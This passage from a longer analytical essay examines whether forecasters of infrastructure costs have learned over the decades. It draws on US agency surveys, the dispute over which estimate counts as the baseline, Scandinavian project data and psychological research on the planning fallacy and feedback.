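| Bureau of Reclamation, 1955 | 103 | 177 | 96 |
| Bureau of Reclamation, 1960, all projects | 128 | 72 | 49 |
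| Bureau of Reclamation, 1960, estimated and begun since the Second World War | 54 | 9 | −4 |

Congressional committees criticised the Corps's estimates in 1951 and 1952, and Congress scrutinised the Bureau's in 1955. Hufschmidt and Gerin concluded that the Corps had improved significantly since the early 1950s. This is evidence that large biases can shrink within about a decade, but not that experience alone shrinks them, since the improvement followed political pressure.

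Part of the apparent improvement also has little to do with forecasting. In the 1964 survey, even the Corps's older group of projects cost 17 percent less than its price-adjusted estimates. Forecasters made those estimates between 1933 and 1953, much the same period as the estimates in the 1951 survey, where the total overrun was 31 percent. Later learning cannot explain this difference, because the estimates are of the same age. The two surveys covered different projects, and the 1951 survey used the Corps's current cost estimates, while the 1964 survey covered completed projects.

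Comparing the two groups within the 1964 survey avoids that problem. After adjustment for price changes, both groups of estimates were too high, the newer ones by more, so accuracy had not improved. Hufschmidt and Gerin warn that a trend towards overestimation is not a real improvement, and that the price adjustment was crude. Most of the Corps's districts used a single national index, which could more than quadruple an estimate if decades passed before the project was finished.

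The Bureau of Reclamation's record is more convincing. Its 54 post-war projects cost 4 percent less than their adjusted estimates, while the other 74 projects in the same survey cost about 77 percent more. But some of the surveyed projects were unfinished, so their final costs were still forecasts. The newest projects probably had the most time left to overrun.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that builds dams and power stations, apparently had no overall bias to correct in its cost estimates. Its 34 projects from 1933 to 1966 cost 5 percent less in total than it had estimated, and only about a third of them overran. The authority included expected price rises in its estimates wherever it could. Its dams and reservoirs cost 22 percent more in total than estimated, but most of those overruns were on projects it built or began during the Second World War.

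### Two centuries of American public works

Over a longer period, cost overruns on American public works seem to have grown. In *Digging the Dirt at Public Expense*, Engerman and Sokoloff (2006) collected the ratios of actual to projected cost for projects from the Erie Canal, begun in 1817, to their own time. They found much larger overruns in the modern era than in the early nineteenth century. In the abstract of an earlier version, Engerman and Sokoloff (2004) wrote that the ratios "have risen sharply over the last half-century".

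The Erie Canal was 363 miles long, more than ten times as long as any other canal then in the Americas, so its planners had almost no comparable experience to draw on. According to figures the Cato Institute takes from Engerman and Sokoloff, it cost 46 percent more than projected. When New York State later enlarged it, with the original project as a guide, the overrun was 142 percent. Engerman and Sokoloff suggest that the state supervised the original work well and became less careful in the enthusiasm for canals that followed.

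Other evidence makes the early period look worse. The Cato Institute also cites a congressional committee that reviewed 25 river and harbour projects in 1836 and found that every one had exceeded its budget, many by 50 percent or more. A list of major works is also not a random sample, because people tend to remember recent projects that went badly wrong, and few remember an ordinary canal from the 1830s, whatever it cost. An upward trend across such a list is therefore weaker evidence than a similar trend in one agency's complete records.

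If the rise in overruns is real, it is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of any of the explanations. Experience should have reduced honest errors, and stable incentives to understate costs should have kept overruns roughly level. Something must have changed, such as the quality of supervision, the strength of the incentives or the projects themselves.

A fall in the published average overrun from one decade to another may reflect differences between the studies rather than better forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues list studies in which the average overrun on American roads was 26 percent in 1973, 5 percent in 2004 and 9 percent in 2007. The 1973 study did not correct for inflation, and the 2004 one included maintenance and resurfacing contracts, which are much easier to forecast than a new motorway. Cantarelli and colleagues think such averages differ mainly because some studies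 correct for inflation and others do not.

### Whether projects became harder to forecast

Forecasters may have become more skilled while their task got harder. In their 2004 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested one version of this idea by checking whether projects had grown larger. Road projects had grown by about 2.3 percent a year in constant prices, a rate that doubles their size in 31 years. Railways, bridges and tunnels also seemed to have grown, but chance could explain those results.

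Growth in project size would hide improvement in forecasting only if larger projects had larger percentage overruns. The researchers found no sign of this for roads and railways. After excluding two projects that had taken 13 years or more, they found that each doubling of the forecast cost of a bridge or tunnel went with about 7 extra percentage points of overrun. If bridges and tunnels did grow at the estimated 1.9 percent a year, this would have added nearly 6 points to their average overrun over 30 years, enough to hide a modest improvement in forecasting. But roads are the only type of project that clearly grew, and size made no detectable difference to their overruns.

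Size is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short tunnel under a crowded city can be much harder to forecast than a long one under farmland. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that complexity is difficult to measure, though they saw no sign that it had distorted their results. Duration is another possible measure. They estimate that overruns grow by 4.6 points for each year a project takes, so if projects in the 1990s typically took two years longer than those in the 1930s, their overruns would be about 9 points larger. The researchers did not test whether projects had become slower, and such a test would be hard to interpret because an unrealistic plan can cause both the delay and the overrun.

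Harder projects do not necessarily have larger average overruns, because greater uncertainty alone produces both overestimates and underestimates. The average rises only if forecasters repeatedly leave out new costs, such as those of safety requirements tightened after the decision to build. Forecasters who knew that requirements were getting stricter could have added an allowance to their next estimates. Increasing difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation for slow progress over a decade or two, but a weaker one for a bias that lasted 70 years.

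### Missing records and unpublished data

Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe that badly overrun projects are under-represented in their data. If the share of missing projects stayed the same over the decades, every period's average overrun would be too low by a similar amount, and the trend would be unaffected. But record-keeping changes, so that share may have changed too. If agencies in the 1930s mostly kept the accounts of their successes, while later auditors also published the failures, the recorded average could have stayed level while the true one fell. If agencies instead became better at withholding embarrassing figures, overruns could have worsened without the recorded average rising.

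The data have gaps that vary with time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected 12 projects completed before 1915 because they had no reliable price index for those years. In the group of 111, they knew the relevant dates for every bridge and tunnel but for only 40 of the 167 roads. Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected about a quarter of the cost data they found, often because they could not tell which year's prices or which baseline the figures used. Such details are probably harder to recover for older projects.

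Other researchers cannot easily check how much these gaps matter. The database behind this research has grown to more than 16,000 projects of 25 types, but it is not openly accessible, as Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (*Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*). He also notes that none of the articles he reviewed specifies the price indices or exchange rates used to make costs comparable.

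Välilä, who works for the European Investment Bank and University College London, does not dispute the forecast errors and considers the database's value for studying them "beyond question". He objects to the further conclusion that typical projects leave society worse off. A project can cost more and attract fewer users than forecast and still be worth building. He simulated 1,000 projects with the average errors in the database, making assumptions about their benefits, lifetimes and discount rates. Benefits exceeded costs in 87.5 percent of the simulated projects.

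His point about price indices matters more for the trend. If the index for the 1970s understated construction inflation by 2 percentage points a year, and the average payment came four years after the estimate, a project with a perfectly accurate estimate would appear to have overrun by about 8 percent. The opposite error in another decade's index would make overruns look too small. Errors of this size could create or conceal a trend of 10 percentage points over 30 years, and outsiders can't check for them without the indices and the figures for each project.

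## Which estimate counts as the forecast

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui think that much of the measured overrun has little to do with bad forecasting. They say planners change a project so much after the estimate that researchers are comparing the estimated cost of one project with the final cost of another. If so, persistent overruns are weak evidence about whether forecasters learn.

### A tunnel that grew on paper

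The estimated cost of Norway's Rogfast road tunnel rose in real terms from NOK 3.4 billion in 2002 to NOK 16.8 billion at the formal investment decision in 2017, according to Welde (2018) in *Cost Escalation before the Formal Decision to Build*. In those 15 years, planners made the tunnel 20 percent longer, added a second tube, increased the lanes from two to four and added more surface roads.

Construction prices also rose by about 70 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 30 percent. If Welde adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, the faster rise in construction prices accounts for an increase of about 31 percent (1.70 ÷ 1.30), out of a total increase of almost 400 percent. Welde thinks many of the original assumptions were probably unrealistic too.

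When a project changes, its overrun has two parts:

actual cost − estimated cost = (actual cost − cost of the original design) + (cost of the original design − estimated cost)

A cost overrun combines the cost of changes to the design with the forecaster's error in pricing the original design. Suppose a forecaster estimates £100 million for a bypass, a minister later adds a junction, and the road costs £130 million. If the bypass would have cost £110 million without the junction, the overrun is 30 percent but the pricing error is only 10 percent. In practice, the two are hard to separate because nobody builds the original design, so its true cost remains unknown.

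### The case against the 2002 baseline

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the data, method and conclusions of the 2002 paper. They distinguished "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and definition, from "psycho-strategists", who attribute them to deception, the planning fallacy and unjustified optimism.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's best argument is about the baseline for measuring overruns. The 2002 paper assumes that researchers can usually identify when someone decided to build. But as TransportXtra reported, the two object that no international standard specifies how detailed an estimate must be by then. One government might approve a railway from a sketch, and another only after extensive ground surveys. The first would probably have larger overruns even if its forecasters were just as good. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui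 prefer to use the budget at contract award, when planners have settled more of the design.

They also cited an analysis by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which 66 percent of Australian projects finished on or under budget, compared with 14 percent of projects in the 2002 sample.

Their objection that 258 projects were far too few, when the world had built many thousands, is weaker. Once a population is much larger than the sample, the population's size hardly affects the precision of an average, which is why pollsters need about as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States. A sample of any size can still be unrepresentative, but the 2002 paper had already acknowledged that its own probably was.

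### Whether a change of scope is a forecasting error

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is right for judging contractors' performance. But Flyvbjerg and his colleagues wanted to know whether decision-makers had accurate information when they approved a project, and a budget prepared later cannot have informed the approval. Their argument is convincing, because a parliament that approves a bypass for £100 million and pays £130 million had the wrong figure when it committed to the project, whatever the reason.

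They also found serious problems in the Australian evidence. The Grattan analysts had no early cost data for 68 percent of the projects and assumed that none of these had overrun early. They also removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main dataset as outliers. In a smaller set of 51 projects that they compiled themselves, 65 percent overran and the average overrun was 52 percent. One of Love's earlier studies makes his case harder to argue. In it, 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded the budget at contract award, so overruns can evidently be common even when measured from a later baseline.

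Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that planners know designs grow and ground conditions cause trouble, yet repeatedly allow too little for both. When bias leads planners to leave out necessary work, someone has to add it later as a change of scope, which raises the cost. The change of scope is a cause of the overrun, but the root cause is the bias.

Norwegian records partly support them. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025), in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a report on early cost control, examined the change logs of Norwegian public projects and found that 75 percent of the changes raised costs and 18 percent lowered them. The logs also include inflation adjustments, which nearly always raise costs. Even so, a forecaster who knew these proportions could expect a project's cost to rise without knowing which changes would raise it.

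Promoters may also enlarge a project deliberately once it has support. *Early Underestimation of Costs* (Welde, 2014) examined 12 Norwegian projects to explain why some costs rise dramatically. It listed "strategic scope creep" as a main cause in four of them and strategic underestimation in only one. Cost increases that come from a change of scope can therefore still involve deception.

But Flyvbjerg and colleagues go too far if they treat every change of scope as a sign of bias. If a city's population grows unexpectedly and the council pays for two extra stations, the final cost rises even though the forecaster may have priced the original line correctly. If all growth in scope counts as underestimation, no record of scope changes could be evidence against the bias explanation. A fair test would separate work the original project needed from extras chosen later.

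Such a test would help explain overruns, but it isn't needed to count them. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a book appendix, counts any final cost above the approved budget as an overrun, even if the owner gets a much better building.

*On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) continued the dispute, attributing the apparent support for the planning fallacy to "methodological artifacts". One way to make progress is to follow the same projects through successive estimates, which at least shows when the costs rise.

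### Swedish projects from the first plan to the final cost

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, did this for Sweden. He works at Linköping University and at the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans the projects, so he knows the process well but is not independent of it.

The Swedish government adopts a twelve-year investment plan for roads and railways and revises it every four years. A project normally enters the plan in years 7 to 12. It moves to years 4 to 6 while planners settle the design, and then to years 1 to 3 once it is ready to start. Each move requires a government decision, so ministers have several chances to stop a project that has become too expensive.

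Eliasson used the plans of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. He followed all 292 investments that first entered the plan in 2010 or later and appeared in at least two successive plans, including unfinished ones. He adjusted for price changes using the agency's construction cost index. That index rose by about 39 percent between the first and last plans, while general prices rose by about 16 percent, so adjusting only for general inflation would have made the cost increases look larger.

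The estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between first inclusion and readiness to start, but few projects were close to that average. Estimates rose for about 70 percent of projects. Half of all projects had increases of 20 percent or less, and three quarters had increases below 50 percent. The most common change was near zero.

A minority of projects with very large increases must therefore have pulled up the average. Estimates for the half with the smallest increases rose by at most 20 percent, which added at most 10 points to the average. Those for the next quarter rose by at most 50 percent, which added at most 12.5 points. The remaining quarter must have added at least 35 points, so their estimates rose by about 140 percent or more on average. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, which is lower than its average cost when a few projects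 become far more expensive than the rest.

Once the government had given the go-ahead, costs rose by only 7 percent on average in these data. Eliasson also examined a second, partly overlapping dataset of all 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, and compared their final costs with two late estimates:

| Baseline estimate | Average overrun | Median overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
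| Last national plan before the go-ahead | 11% | 4% | 36 points |
| Go-ahead decision | 4% | 1% | 22 points |

Roads and railways both overran the estimate made at the go-ahead by 4 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for roads and 45 percent for railways in the 2002 sample. With 276 projects, chance would typically move the average by about 1.3 points, so the 4 percent is probably a small but real bias. The standard deviation was 22 points, so individual forecasts were still often far off.

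These results make it unlikely that Swedish forecasters simply use methods that understate costs. As Eliasson points out, such methods would make the late estimates too low as well. Optimism or deception could still make the early estimates too low. Planners can be more optimistic when they know little about the ground, and a promoter has less reason to understate the cost once the project is safe from cancellation.

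### Norway and Italy

In *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, Welde and Odeck (2017) found much the same pattern on Norwegian roads. Early estimates can rise quickly. Welde compared the estimates for 38 road and rail projects in the national plan for 2014–2023 with those in the next plan, which began four years later. The estimates rose by 49 percent on average, and more than 90 percent of the projects had a higher estimate in the later plan.

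One of the 12 projects in Welde's earlier study, the double-track railway from Sandvika to Asker, cost 19 percent less than the estimate at the decision to build. But that estimate was 137 percent higher than the first one, so the railway cost about 91 percent more than first estimated. A study that used the later estimate as its baseline would count the railway as under budget.

In *On the magnitude of cost overruns throughout the project life-cycle*, Cavalieri, Cristaudo and Guccio (2019) studied Italian road projects that started and finished between 2000 and 2013. They found significant overruns during construction, although the contracting authorities seemed to systematically overestimate the final cost.

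These findings can both be true if they use different baselines. Suppose an authority sets aside €120 million for a road, signs a contract for €90 million and finally pays €110 million. The road costs 22 percent more than the contract price but 8 percent less than the amount set aside. Eliasson suggests that Italian authorities may fear overruns so much that they set aside too much money, which contractors can then exploit. If so, more cautious estimates may raise the final cost.

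### Committing to a project before the formal decision

The formal decision to build is a good baseline only if decision-makers can still reject the project at that point. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the real decision often comes much earlier, and that overruns measured from then are typically substantially higher. They conclude that their own figures are, if anything, too low. Cantarelli and colleagues call this early commitment "lock-in" and say that estimates made at the time of the real decision are usually lower than later ones.

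In Sweden, each revision of the national plan usually drops fewer than five projects, and often none, so in practice the government chooses a project when it first enters the plan. It makes that choice using an estimate that later rises by almost 60 percent on average. The accurate estimate comes when the choice is largely over. Welde describes a similar pattern in Norway, where decision-makers may approve a project even if its budget is three times the first estimate. The Norwegian government expressed concern about the increases in its plan for 2018–2029, but planning continued.

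Cancelling a project is politically difficult. Voters see a project in the plan as a promise, and they tend to resent losing it more than they welcome what the money might buy instead. Towns and companies may already have planned housing or factories around a new railway. The agency has also already spent years and a lot of money on the design.

According to Eliasson, early commitment also makes projects more expensive. A municipality whose cooperation is essential can demand a better station or an expensive tunnel, knowing that the government is unlikely to abandon the project. Project managers want the project built and have little reason to look for a cheaper design if the cost is within the estimate. Each addition has supporters, but nobody defends the project that will lose its funding, because it hasn't been identified yet. Some of the cost growth therefore results from the commitment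 and would occur even if the forecaster had priced the original design correctly.

Ministers who commit early also choose between projects when their information is worst. Adding the same percentage to every early estimate could correct the total budget, but it would not change the ranking of similar projects.

The real decision is hard to date because there may be no vote or document that marks it. A researcher who picks the date afterwards could be tempted to choose the one with the lowest estimate. A less arbitrary rule would be to use the first stage after which governments almost never cancel a project. In Sweden, that stage is the project's first inclusion in the plan.

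### How the baseline can create or hide learning

Researchers can disagree about whether forecasters have learned even if they agree about every cost. Take an invented country whose typical project has these figures, in millions and in constant prices:

| Period | First estimate | Estimate at the formal decision | Final cost | Overrun from the first estimate | Overrun from the formal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
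| 1980s | 100 | 125 | 150 | 50% | 20% |
| 2010s | 100 | 145 | 150 | 50% | 3% |

Someone who measures overruns from the estimate at the formal decision would find a large improvement, while someone who measures from the first estimate would find none. The improvement may have come about because forecasters got better at late estimates, or only because parliament started voting later, when more of the design was ready. If a parliament starts voting earlier instead, the overrun measured from the formal decision might stay level even though forecasters have improved at every stage.

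For some projects in the 2002 test for a trend, the researchers had only an estimate made after the decision to build. If this was more common among the older projects, the sample understates the early overruns, and the test could have missed a real improvement in forecasts.

Swedish road forecasts may have improved, or only the baseline may have changed. The older Swedish roads that the 2002 paper cites overran by significantly more than 20 percent on average, while Eliasson finds an average overrun of 4 percent for roads finished between 2004 and 2022. However, Eliasson reports no trend over time, and a fair comparison would need estimates from the same stage of planning in both periods.

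A recent Norwegian reform presents a similar difficulty. Since 2017, the Ministry of Finance has required large state projects to set a cost target for the detailed planning phase. In the 20 projects that Welde, Aass and Haaskjold examined, the estimate at the end of that phase averaged only 3 percent above the target. They think the increases would probably have been much larger without the target. But officials set the target after the government has chosen the type of project, and the researchers did not measure how much costs rose between that choice and the target. The estimates that informed the choice may be no more accurate than they were before the reform.

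Forecasters also get much clearer feedback on late estimates than on early ones. A late estimate is for nearly the same project that the agency builds, so the final cost is a reasonable test of it. An early estimate may be for a version of the project that nobody builds. Swedish planning documents sometimes list what planners added or removed, but according to Eliasson they rarely, if ever, give the cost of those changes. Without those figures, an engineer whose early estimate proved far too low cannot easily tell how much of the gap came from bad pricing and how much from later design changes. Honest forecasters could therefore become good at late estimates while learning little about how to improve early ones.

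## What individual forecasters learn from experience

Even an engineer who knows how earlier estimates turned out may make the same error again. The learning argument holds only if people learn from experience. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how long a task will take and then checking when they finish.

### Forecasting from the plan instead of the record

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case itself, such as the design of a particular tunnel and the rock around it, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. They argued that forecasters rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out.

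They called the resulting error in plans the planning fallacy, and they explained why it usually leads to optimism. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. With ten independent problems that each have a 10 percent chance of occurring,

chance of at least one problem = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

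A forecaster who considers possible problems one at a time can correctly judge each one unlikely and still produce a plan that will probably fail. According to Kahneman and Tversky, the margin people add for delays is usually too small, because they start from the planned figure and stay too close to it.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared errors of intuition to visual illusions, which still look real to people who know they are illusions. If the comparison is right, a forecaster can know that projects usually cost more than planned and still find the current plan convincing.

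*Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team that Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how long the draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet Fox's own forecast, made minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

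The team talked about this for a few minutes and then carried on. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

According to the learning argument, experience like Fox's should correct a forecast, and he had no obvious reason to understate the time. But he had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the final result a fluke. The story is also a recollection. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes a version that Kahneman and Lovallo published in 1993, some 17 years after the meeting. The story is good evidence that an honest expert can overlook a record he knows well, but not of how often this happens.

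### What students predicted and what they thought about

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reported five experiments with university students in Canada. In the first, 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis predicted when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before data collection ended had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

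The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (correlation 0.77). Similarly, an estimator could be good at telling expensive tunnels from cheap ones and still underestimate the cost of them all.

In the second experiment, 104 students chose tasks they intended to finish within a week. They expected their academic work to take 5.8 days on average, and it took 10.7. They were 74 percent certain of meeting these predictions, but only 37 percent did. The researchers told some students in advance that they would check the predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. This makes it less likely that the students were only trying to look good, though they lost nothing by being wrong.

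In their third experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work and 7 percent were about past experience. Only 1 percent were about past problems.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the learning argument because the researchers varied how much the students used their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish this one if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

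| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished within predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past assignments made no detectable difference to the students' predictions, even though they had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline. Having students apply that experience to the new assignment removed the average bias. An honest bias can therefore persist when people remember their own record, but a short exercise can correct it. A defender of the learning argument could reasonably reply that professional forecasters had 70 years to discover such an exercise.

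The exercise removed the students' overall bias but did not reduce their typical error, because some became too pessimistic while others stayed too optimistic.

It is unclear why the exercise worked. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that imagining any more pessimistic scenario might have had the same effect, whether or not it drew on past experience. The students' memories were also a poor guide to this assignment. They finished it several days before the deadline, so they were partly right to expect to do better than usual.

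### Explaining away past delays

Remembering past delays may not help, partly because people can usually find a cause for each one that seems unlikely to recur. In the third experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. Assistants rated the explanations on seven-point scales. The causes students gave for their own delays scored 4.7 for how temporary they were, against 3.8 for their friends' delays. Students also described the causes of their own delays as more specific to the task.

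An engineer's first tunnel might go over budget because of an unmapped fault in the rock, and the second because a contractor went bankrupt. Both explanations can be true, and neither problem is especially likely to affect the third tunnel. The engineer could investigate each overrun carefully and still forecast the third tunnel's cost without allowing for a different unexpected problem.

The evidence that people explain away past delays is weaker than the evidence that they are optimistic. The students chose which delay to describe, and they may have remembered unusual ones. In the fourth experiment, participants who finished late also gave more temporary reasons than those who finished on time. But people with more settled lives may finish on time more often and be right that their circumstances are stable.

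People are less optimistic about other people's work. In the fifth experiment, 123 new students each predicted when one of the students from the fourth experiment would finish the computer assignment. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record while predicting, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the assignment.

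This result supports Flyvbjerg's doubt that outside consultants could honestly remain optimistic for decades. If consultants resembled these observers, their estimates would be too high. But many consultants also design the project, and someone who has spent two years planning a railway is no longer much like an observer. Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a case, or intense involvement in it, makes the record of other cases seem less relevant. A reviewer who spends a week checking someone else's estimate is more like an observer.

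### Whether people remember how long things took

Buehler and colleagues assumed that people have useful memories but fail to apply them. A rival explanation is that people do consult their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) tested this by giving people accurate figures. In two experiments, students counted paper or wrote essays. Before the students predicted how long a task would take, the researchers told them how long a similar one had actually taken them. In a third, the researchers approached people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

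Experience without such figures can make people more optimistic. In an earlier experiment, 23 students who had never folded a certain type of paper rabbit predicted that folding three would take 20 minutes, but it took 11. Another 22 students folded three first and then estimated that it had taken 10 minutes, but it had taken 13.5 (all times are medians). In a larger experiment, students who had already folded three rabbits underestimated how long three more would take.

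A database of accurate figures should help infrastructure forecasters immediately if they misremember the past, but it will achieve little if they ignore the record, unless someone also makes them apply it. Both explanations may be right, but for different tasks. Folding paper takes a few minutes of continuous work, whereas the date a student submits a thesis also depends on illness, other courses and procrastination.

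Memory should matter less to an engineer who can look up the final accounts. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues needed four years to assemble reliable costs for their 2002 sample, so many engineers have probably had to rely on memory or hearsay. People remember durations as too short, but these experiments did not test whether they also remember costs as too low.

### Experienced estimators

Most of these experiments involved students, but some evidence comes from people who estimate for a living. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd, who found that professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. Overhauls recur and have a clear finish date, so these engineers should have had better opportunities to learn than someone forecasting the cost of a tunnel.

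Kidd's engineers made their predictions in groups, which may have made them more optimistic. In a 2005 study, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin compared individual and group predictions. According to a summary in the magazine The Psychologist, people who estimated together tended to think more positively, for example about their own skill and their team-mates' ability. Teams produce most infrastructure estimates, and discussion among colleagues will not necessarily correct one member's optimism.

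Experienced managers can also keep underestimating costs as a project proceeds. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 44 chemical plants that used new processes. Their owners included 3M, Du Pont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice the initial estimates on average, and at every later stage managers still underestimated the cost of finishing them. However, plants of a new kind have few close precedents. Managers also compete for their company's money, which gives them reasons to keep estimates low, so the study doesn't show that the underestimates were honest.

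Software developers are easier to study because they can finish a task in hours. Gruschke and Jørgensen asked five student developers and ten professionals to estimate a series of programming tasks and told them after each one how far off they had been. Most were overconfident in their estimates at first.

In a larger experiment, researchers in Norway paid 20 software professionals close to their usual fees to estimate and complete the same five tasks. Ten of them, chosen by coin toss, had to spend at least half an hour after each task analysing their errors and writing down what they had learned. The reviews made no difference to accuracy. Over the last four tasks, the median error was 50 percent of the actual effort for those who did the reviews and 49 percent for the others.

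Both groups improved, from median errors of 60 to 70 percent on the first task to about 30 percent on the fifth. This is some evidence that people learn by doing, although the later tasks may have been easier to estimate. The experiment provides little evidence about whether experience removes optimism, because the estimates on the last four tasks were already about as likely to be too high as too low.

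On each of the first three tasks, one of the developers put the chance that the actual effort would fall within 10 percent of his estimate at about 50 percent. It fell outside that range all three times. Developers who received results like these typically lowered their confidence only slightly, if at all, and concentrated on how to estimate better next time.

The researchers then gave 83 other professionals the same results and asked how much to trust the original developers' next estimates. On the fourth task, the outsiders' confidence was slightly below the actual success rate, while the developers' had been 79 percent above it. As with the students, people drew more realistic conclusions from someone else's record than from their own.

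### From small tasks to large projects

All of these experiments involve much smaller stakes than a railway, and most are about time rather than money. A student writing a thesis works largely alone and has no professional standards to follow, while an infrastructure estimate passes through several offices and may have to satisfy an external reviewer. These safeguards could remove a bias that one person working alone fails to correct.

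The experiments also rarely follow the same person for long. Buehler and colleagues measured each student's predictions once or twice and relied on the students' own recollections of earlier work. They cite older laboratory studies in which people kept planning too many errands despite repeated evidence that they could not finish them all. Those studies come closer to testing learning directly, but a few laboratory sessions are very different from a 30-year career.

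The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes would make forecasts more accurate. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reviews experiments in which payment for accurate predictions reduced the bias, while payment for finishing quickly increased it. The paper attributes the bias to people's enjoyment of expecting a task to be easy, which can outweigh the harm from planning badly. These findings are compatible if penalties reduce the bias without removing it.

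If a reward for speed makes people sincerely more optimistic, pressure from a promoter could lower an engineer's estimate without the engineer deciding to mislead anyone. This would make honest and dishonest forecasts harder to tell apart.

Despite these limits, the evidence is worth taking seriously because it is broad. *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to improve such predictions, reports that researchers have found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. An honest bias that persists despite experience is therefore common. But finding it in a student's predictions about a thesis does not show that it caused the overruns on railways, where other causes could produce the same figures.

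### When experience teaches

People become expert at some things through practice. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein asked why professional intuition is sometimes excellent and sometimes badly wrong. Klein had studied experts' successes and Kahneman had mostly studied errors, but they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn it.

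Larrick and Feiler give similar conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, drawing on Brehmer (1980) and Einhorn and Hogarth (1978). Experience produces expertise only if it provides immediate and accurate feedback, and feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

Infrastructure costs are partly predictable. Nobody can foresee the exact overrun on one tunnel, but railways in the 2002 sample overran by more than roads on average, and a forecaster could in principle learn the typical overrun for each. A good poker player can similarly learn which bets pay off in the long run without knowing the next card. The infrastructure forecaster's greater difficulty is getting enough feedback.

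Consider a weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain on 220 working days a year, and an engineer who estimates the cost of one tunnel every three years and learns each final cost ten years later. Over a 30-year career, their opportunities to learn are very different:

| | Weather forecaster | Tunnel forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 6,600 | 10 |
| Outcomes seen before retirement | about 6,600 | 7 |
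| Wait for each outcome | 1 day | 10 years |
| Forecasts made before seeing the first outcome | 1 | 4 |

Because costs become known so late, the seven outcomes give the engineer only one chance in a career to correct an estimate, check the effect and act on it. The engineer learns the cost of the first tunnel in year 10 and can apply the lesson to the estimate due in year 12. The result of that correction arrives in year 22. If the correction was too small, the engineer can try again in year 24, but will retire before the result comes in.

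Forecasters also take much longer to distinguish their errors from chance when they see few outcomes. If it rains on 45 of 100 days for which the weather forecaster gave a 30 percent chance, the gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce, assuming the days are independent. A busy forecaster could collect those 100 days within a year or two. The engineer would need about 31 finished projects to detect the average overrun on bridges and tunnels in the 2002 sample equally clearly (three times the standard deviation of 62.4, divided by the average of 33.8, then squared). At one estimate every three years, the last result would arrive after a century.

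These careers are invented, and many real ones offer more feedback. Someone who estimates small road schemes may see several finished each year. An engineer on large projects also gets some quick feedback, since contractors' bids show whether the unit prices were realistic. Such an engineer could become very good at pricing concrete but remain poor at judging how much the cost of a whole tunnel will exceed its first estimate. Years of success with unit prices might even make the engineer overconfident about the total.

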